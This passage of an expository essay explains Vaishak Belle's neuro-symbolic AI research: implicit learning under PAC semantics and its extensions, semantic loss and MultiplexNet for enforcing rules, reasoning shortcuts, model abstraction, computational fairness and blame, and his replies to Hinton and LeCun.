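He illustrates it with an aviary. We know that its birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. If 90 out of 100 birds refuse fish at feeding time, our knowledge entails that those 90 aren't penguins and therefore fly. We can conclude that roughly 90% or more of the birds can fly, even though we never saw one in the air. The program can reach this conclusion without stating the rule "birds here don't eat fish", which is true of most of the birds but not all.

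Each example in the aviary is a single bird, so the result is a statistic about birds. In the first-order version of 2019, each example is a partial view of a whole world. It marks every basic statement as true, false or unobserved, and which statements are unobserved may depend on the world itself. A rule is *witnessed* in an example if the observed facts make it true for every name on the relevant finite list. "Everyone is a graduate student or a professor" is witnessed for Charles, Logan and Jean if the example marks each of them as a graduate student or as a professor.

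Given a knowledge base, a query and m examples, the procedure does the following for each example:

1. It chooses k names from the example that appear in neither the knowledge base nor the query, where k is at least the largest number of variables in any rule.
2. It writes out the knowledge base and the negation of the query for these names and the ones already mentioned, and fills in the observed facts.
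3. It checks for a contradiction. If any choice of k names produces one, the example counts as a success.

The output is the proportion of successes. Belle and Juba's theorem relates this proportion to the true validity when

$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\gamma^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

where γ is the margin of error and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The output exceeds the validity of "if the knowledge base is true, so is the query" by at most γ. The theorem also limits how much the procedure can miss. Suppose there are unwritten rules, with at most k variables each, that would entail the query if someone added them to the knowledge base. If an example witnesses all of them together with probability at least p, the output is at least p − γ.

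At 95% confidence, 738 examples are enough for a margin of 0.05, and 18,445 for a margin of 0.01. These numbers don't depend on how many objects exist or how many rules are conceivable, because the program tests one query rather than choosing among rules. The errors of the unwritten rules don't accumulate either, because the theorem is based on how often an example witnesses all of those rules at once.

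The check for a contradiction can still take a very long time. Belle and Juba offer a faster version that limits how many times the program may split an "or" into separate cases. With no splits, the program only looks up facts and draws their immediate consequences. For any fixed number of splits, the running time is polynomial, but the program misses conclusions that need more splits.

The theorem's guarantee for unseen objects is limited. A finite example can never show that a rule is true of infinitely many objects, so Belle and Juba leave out queries with quantifiers. They argue that a finite list is enough for queries about named individuals, since the other objects behave identically. Ge and Juba, writing seven years later, observe that nothing checks the unwritten rules on the rest of the domain, so each is "justified only on this finite fragment". If the examples contain no facts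 about a new individual, Jean, they can't show that an unwritten rule such as "everyone has a library card" holds for her. Only the rules that people wrote down apply to her automatically, and the data can help only through what they reveal about others. Belle and Juba's procedure also returns a number rather than a rule that a person could read, and their paper reports no experiments.

### Arithmetic, noisy readings and other people's beliefs

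Later papers extended the method to other kinds of knowledge. *Polynomial-time Implicit Learnability in SMT* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2020) applied it to arithmetic constraints such as 2x + y > 10. Previously, researchers had to prove for each logic that its proofs remain valid when observed values replace variables. Mocanu and colleagues showed that this is true whenever a solver is sound and complete, meaning that it gives the right answer on every problem in its language. Implicit learning can then use existing solvers unmodified, and it runs in polynomial time if the solver does.

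Real measurements are also imprecise, so *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2020) allows each observation to be an interval. Its example is a fitness watch that calculates stress as heart rate − 5 × (blood oxygen − 90) and raises an alarm above 50. A heart rate of 92 with 99% oxygen gives 47, which is too low for an alarm. If the oxygen value is missing, a heart rate above 100 is enough, because oxygen can't exceed 100% and so the formula subtracts at most 50. Two of the example's three readings entail the alarm, and the watch accepts the query because its designers tolerate failure in up to 40% of readings. The three readings only illustrate the method, since a sample that small has a margin of error of about 0.7 at 95% confidence.

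The same paper contains the first implementation of the approach. The task was to find the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest possible pollution, under constraints that the program had to infer from examples. The implicit method repeatedly tested whether the value could be better than some bound, halving the interval of possible values each time. It was compared with IncaLP, which first learned an explicit set of constraints and then optimised. On noise-free problems with two to four variables, the implicit method found similarly good values in much less time, and its advantage grew with the number of variables and examples.

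The results with noise were more mixed. On the pollution problem, IncaLP failed to find any constraints in 30 of 120 runs with mild noise, in 71 with stronger noise, and in 82 when 1% of the examples had the wrong label. When it succeeded on noisy data, its estimate was closer to the true minimum of 32.15, but nearly always below that minimum and so unachievable. The implicit method gave cautious values that were always achievable. Rader and colleagues say their program doesn't replace IncaLP, because some users need the explicit constraints. The experiment used a handful of numerical variables fixed in advance, so it doesn't test the 2019 theorem about infinite domains.

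*Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) extand implicit learning to what agents believe about one another. In its example, two players each draw one of four cards, and the higher card wins. A player who sees that her card is a 4 can infer that she has won and that her opponent doesn't know it yet. The method translates these nested beliefs into propositional logic. It requires a full statement of what each agent initially knows, and it assumes that observations add to this knowledge and never contradict it.

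### Learning rules for everyone

Two papers from 2026, which Juba wrote without Belle, address gaps in the 2019 result. *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) adds statements about probabilities and averages. Suppose a laboratory gives a drug a second trial only if it shrinks more than 80% of the tumours it treats. Some results are missing, but the available ones place the success rate between 25% and 45%. The program can conclude, without estimating the missing results, that the drug won't get a second trial.

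The extension required a change to the procedure, and Ge and colleagues use a lottery to explain why. The 2019 method may choose different names for each example. If it did so when estimating the probability that a ticket wins, it could choose the winning ticket in every draw, which would make it seem that tickets always win. The new method uses the same names for every example. It runs in polynomial time when the complexity of the proofs is bounded, but Ge and colleagues do not claim that it scales in practice.

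Ge and Juba's October 2026 paper is about learning rules that apply to every object. It follows a suggestion from the end of the 2019 paper to accept a rule unless the data contradict it. This is safe only if violations tend to show up in the data, so Ge and Juba assume that whenever a relevant rule is false in a world, the example from that world reveals a counterexample with probability at least η. If a single rule is not contradicted by 60 examples in which every violation would be visible, we can be 95% confident that it is at least 0.95-valid. If only one violation in ten would be visible, it takes 600 examples. Searching for a proof that combines several rules takes many more.

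The program outputs a proof that people can read. In the paper's example, the knowledge base states that all squirrels live in trees, and the query is whether all squirrels are grey. All the tree-dwellers in the data are grey, so the program uses "everything that lives in trees is grey" as a premise. Combined with the stated rule, this proves that all squirrels are grey, including those nobody has observed. The proof shows which premise came from people and which from data.

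The guarantee depends on η, and the examples can't confirm that η is above zero. If the observations always hid the red squirrels, the data would look the same as if there were none. The method is also guaranteed to find a proof only when the missing rules have no exceptions, a stricter condition than in the 2019 theorem. Ge and Juba report no experiments and list practical applications as future work.

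## Does adding logic make AI easier to trust than a neural network alone?

Belle argues that logic can force a neural network to follow rules, make a model's decisions explainable, and let a program compute ethical notions such as fairness and blame. The evidence is strongest for the claim about following rules, but a system can follow all its rules and still give wrong answers.

### Making a network obey a rule

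A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. To teach a network a rule, Jingyi Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, called *semantic loss*. The penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the outputs obey the rule, calculated using weighted model counting. Suppose the rule is that an image classifier must never choose both "cat" and "dog". If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.5, and treats them as independent, then P is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the penalty is 0.36. Lowering "dog" to 0.4 raises P to 0.76 and reduces the penalty to 0.27, so training to reduce the loss pushes the network towards outputs that obey the rule.

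Training may still leave some penalty for breaking the rules if that improves the fit to the data, and nothing forces the network to follow the rules on new inputs. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks may break such rules after training.

Belle helped to develop a stricter method. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, a paper for the 2022 AAAI conference, build the rule into the network's last layer, so that it cannot produce a forbidden output. Suppose an output must be either at least 2 or at most −2. The layer has one branch for each alternative:

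$$h_1(\tilde{x}) = g(\tilde{x}) + 2 \qquad h_2(\tilde{x}) = -g(-\tilde{x}) - 2$$

Here x̃ is the network's raw output, and g is a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one. If x̃ is 1, the branches give about 3.31 and −2.31, both of which the rule allows. The network also learns how probable each branch is, and training averages the loss over the branches, weighted by these probabilities. A solver first rewrites a more complicated rule as a list of alternatives, each with its own branch. The rules can include linear arithmetic such as x + y ≥ 5, whereas semantic loss handles only true-or-false variables.

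The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) accordingly places MultiplexNet among the methods that guarantee obedience by acting directly on the output. (Belle and Marcus list it with methods that put logic in the loss and call it fuzzy, but Hoernle and colleagues describe it as probabilistic and add no penalty.)

Their main test used CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that are sorted into 20 groups. Maples and oaks, for example, both belong to the group "trees". The rule required the network to give one group a probability above some threshold, such as 95%, even if it was unsure of the exact class.

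| System | Outputs that obey the rule | Correct group | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| Network with a penalty (DL2) | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Network designed by hand for this rule | 100% | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

The penalty increased compliance by only two percentage points. The hand-designed network, which predicts the group before the class, also achieved full compliance, so MultiplexNet's main advantage is that the same method works for many rules. The gains in accuracy are small.

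The rule requires high confidence in some group, which may be the wrong one. MultiplexNet put 14.6% of the photographs in the wrong group. Since its predictions always satisfied the rule, it must have made all those mistakes with high confidence.

Rules can also replace some of the data. In another experiment, each example consisted of four handwritten digits, and the first two added up to the two-digit number formed by the others. MultiplexNet learned from this rule, without any labels, to identify digits with 97.5% accuracy. But the results were sensitive to the network's starting weights, and the figure covers only the best five runs, which Hoernle and colleagues chose without using labels. In a simpler test with artificial data, they told the network which eight boxes the points could lie in. It then fitted unseen points better than an ordinary network or one with a penalty, even with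 only 100 training examples.

The method needs a branch for every alternative, and the number of alternatives can grow exponentially. "(a or b) and (c or d)" has four alternatives, and a rule with 20 such pairs has more than a million.

### Who writes the rules, and what do the symbols mean?

Somebody also has to write a correct rule. Hoernle and colleagues consider the rules that dogs have four legs and that fish are in water. Nobody knows how to state either rule in terms of pixels, and both are false of many photographs, because a dog's legs may be hidden or an angler may be holding the fish. Forcing a network to obey these rules would make it worse. Guaranteeing that a network obeys a rule can also be dangerous if an unforeseen emergency requires breaking it. Hoernle and colleagues reply that experts should still set explicit limits, because these let them test the worst cases they know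 about.

Even a correct rule may not have the intended effect, because what its symbols refer to depends on the network. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a system on pairs of images that each showed a 0 or a 1. A network read the digits, and a logical rule determined whether they differed. The training data gave the correct answer for each pair but did not label the individual digits. The system learned to answer correctly in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

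This is called a *reasoning shortcut*, where the final answers are right although the symbols have the wrong meaning. The swap is harmless when the task is only to tell whether two digits differ. If someone reused the network for addition, it would read two ones as zeros and return 0. Marra and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a driving system learns to represent pedestrians as red lights because it must stop for both. If engineers reuse those concepts in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle may not stop for people.

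Ideally, a system that cannot tell which reading is right would be uncertain about it. Most neuro-symbolic systems can't represent this uncertainty because they treat the symbols as independent. If the system gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. The probability that the digits differ then drops to 0.5 for every pair, so the system can no longer answer the question. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that systems with independent symbols can avoid this problem only in extremely rare cases. When they used a different loss to train a network that assigns probabilities to whole pairs, it answered correctly and still gave each reading of a differing pair a probability of 0.5. Labelling the digits themselves is the most reliable remedy, but it is expensive.

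Belle and Marcus mention such shortcuts as a current concern and hope future systems will overcome them. Until then, anyone who claims that a system obeys a safety rule needs separate evidence that its symbols mean what the rule's author meant. The same is true for a *shield*, which checks a system's proposed actions and blocks forbidden ones. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception.

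### Explaining a model by simplifying it

Belle's main idea about explanation is to replace a detailed model with a simpler one that gives the same answers. The program in the earlier example draws x uniformly between 0 and 1 and checks only whether x is at most 0.7. A single true-or-false variable, *low*, which is true with probability 0.7, can replace x.

Belle gives a general condition for such an *abstraction*. A mapping μ translates each basic statement of the simple model into the language of the detailed one; for example, μ(*low*) is "x ≤ 0.7". The simple model must entail a statement *a* exactly when the detailed model entails μ(*a*). In the probabilistic version, the two models' probabilities must also match.

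The abstraction is exact for questions about *low*, but it can't give the probability that x is below 0.5. If the program also checks whether x is at most 0.4, the abstraction needs a second variable, *very low*, and a rule that *very low* implies *low*. Without that rule, it would give the probability that both are true as 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 instead of 0.4. An exact abstraction can therefore stay small only if the detailed model makes few distinctions that affect the answer. A neural network's output usually depends on many small differences in its inputs, so a small abstraction of it will often be only approximate.

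Belle and Giannis Papantonis, then his doctoral student, reviewed other approaches in a 2021 survey of explainable machine learning. They distinguish models that people can follow directly, such as small decision trees, from opaque ones that need an additional method to explain them, such as estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. Much of the survey follows a fictional data scientist who must explain her models to others. In a talk based on the survey, Belle also asked how people can modify a model as their needs change, which an explanation alone doesn't tell them.

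Whether a neuro-symbolic system is explainable depends on where it uses logic. If a network passes symbols to an explicit set of rules, a person can trace which symbols led to a decision and correct a mistaken one. Marra and colleagues note that this trace is faithful to the rules but doesn't explain how the network arrived at the symbols. If the logic appears only in the loss, no rules remain to inspect after training, so a semantic loss can make a network follow the rules more closely without making it easier to understand.

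Other researchers try to explain the network itself, for instance by identifying which parts carry out a particular computation. Marra and colleagues see such work as a complement to explicit rules. The rules explain how the system gets from symbols to a decision, and studying the network may explain how it gets from an image to symbols.

### Computing fairness and blame

Belle has also applied tractable models to ethical questions. With Michael Varley, he used sum-product networks to find which facts about a loan applicant are statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. A lender can then train its classifier on those facts alone. On a standard set of German credit data, this reduced the difference in how men and women were treated but slightly lowered accuracy. The method implements one idea of fairness, that a decision should not depend on anything that reveals a person's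 sex. Some of the discarded facts may help predict repayment, and the calculation can't determine whether ignoring them is fair to the applicants.

With Lewis Hammond, Belle studied moral responsibility, using a definition of blame by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. It compares what an agent did with an alternative:

$$blame = \max(0,\, P_{action} - P_{alternative}) \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

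The two probabilities are the chances of the bad outcome under each choice. The extra cost of the alternative is c, and N determines how much that cost reduces the blame. Suppose a driver's choice led to a 30% chance of a crash, and braking would have reduced it to 10% at an extra cost of 5. If N is 20, the degree of blame is (0.3 − 0.1) × (20 − 5)/20 = 0.15. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest value among them.

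Hammond and Belle learned such models from data and compared their judgements with people's in lung cancer staging, teamwork and trolley problems, in which someone must choose who is harmed. A model that agreed with people would have captured common opinion, which may be mistaken. The formula does make the sources of disagreement explicit, since two people who accept the definition but assign different blame must differ about the probabilities, the costs or N. Belle and Marcus accept that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify, and say neuro-symbolic AI is no "magic solution for trustworthiness".

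### The replies to Hinton and LeCun

Belle's fullest answer to sceptics is the position paper *On the relevance of logic for AI*, which he first posted on 11 July 2023. An early draft took many of its opponents' views from Twitter because, he wrote, deep-learning experts were unlikely to discuss logic in peer-reviewed venues. He admitted in the draft that a few tweets are too small a sample to represent a whole community. The reviewers wanted published arguments instead, and in a letter of October 2024, *Responses misunderstandings paper v2*, Belle agreed to remove all the tweets and his direct arguments against Hinton. One reviewer, Frank van Harmelen, thought the revised paper was no longer "a pamphlet" and was a useful introduction for newcomers, but that specialists would learn little from it.

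Hinton had compared work on symbols to funding research on gasoline engines, presumably with deep learning as the electric motor. He also argued that since crows solve puzzles without language, by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, an artificial network should be able to learn complicated things in the same way. Belle replied that artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, and that evolution may have given brains structure that a network would lack. He added that symbolic AI never depended on finding symbols in the head. Engineers built aeroplanes from the principles of aerodynamics, without using feathers, and people developed number theory and calculators long before they understood neurons.

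He also argued that testing a system for deduction requires a definition of deduction, which logic provides. This is a good reason to keep logic as a standard for judging AI systems, but it doesn't show that a system must contain logical machinery to meet that standard. Hinton's argument from crows was about what a network could learn.

LeCun made a more technical objection in 2022. He wrote that the best learning methods use the gradient of a loss to find the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce it, and that this is "difficult to reconcile with logic-based symbolic reasoning". A statement that is only true or false gives no such direction. Belle called this view uninformed and pointed to two ways around the problem. Semantic loss uses the probability that a rule is true, which changes smoothly with the network's outputs, as in the example of the cat and the dog. Fuzzy logic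 gives statements degrees of truth. If "the animal is large" is true to degree 0.6 and "the animal is grey" to degree 0.4, one common definition makes "large and grey" true to degree 0.4, the smaller of the two.

Later work strengthens Belle's reply. Marra and colleagues describe systems in which the reasoning program has no gradient. In one method, the program works out which symbols would be consistent with the rules and the correct answer, and the network then trains on those symbols as if they were labels. But LeCun only called this "difficult", and Belle concedes that ordinary first-order logic doesn't lend itself to gradients. Calculating probabilities exactly can also take too much computation to repeat throughout training.

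### Logical oracles and the neural models of 2026

The position paper also claims that purely neural models reason unreliably. The draft with the tweets gave examples from 2023, which are now of historical interest. When GPT-4 was asked to name the daughter of Laura's mother, it answered that it had no personal information about specific individuals. Another test described someone putting some fruit in a bag and then taking all of it out. A chatbot replied that nobody could know how many pieces remained, but said in the same answer that none did. GPT-4 apparently answered this question correctly in a follow-up.

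The later version cites studies of newer systems, including OpenAI o1's poor planning results, and acknowledges that a new architecture or new kinds of data might let neural models reason correctly. In their March 2026 paper, Belle and Marcus still call language models' mathematical and symbolic reasoning "brittle and unreliable". The main studies they cite date from 2022 to 2025.

General-purpose models have since proved major theorems, some of which had been open for decades. That counts against the claim that their native ability is narrow. A proof checker can reject a faulty step, but the model still has to find the argument. But success in mathematics doesn't show that these models are reliable on everyday questions when nobody checks the answers.

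The way many of these proofs are verified better fits another of Belle's proposals, *logical oracles*, which are separate programs that compute or check answers for a neural model. In a 2024 system by Weizhi Tang and Belle, a language model translates a problem about what different people know into formal logic, and a solver works out the answer. Proof checkers such as Lean do a similar job for mathematics. Readers can rely on a checked proof without understanding the network that wrote it. Belle proposed oracles before these developments, so the comparison is an inference.

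How strongly such successes support neuro-symbolic AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. Belle and Marcus include AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, along with language models that run ordinary program code. They leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. Under a definition this broad, almost any leading AI system is neuro-symbolic, so its successes can't show that logic in particular was responsible. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without a solver or checker on the same problems.

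Proof checkers also depend on somebody stating the right goal. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must confirm that the statement matches what they meant. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It is harder for a car that must stop for pedestrians, because the statement has to define a pedestrian and a neural network has to recognise one.
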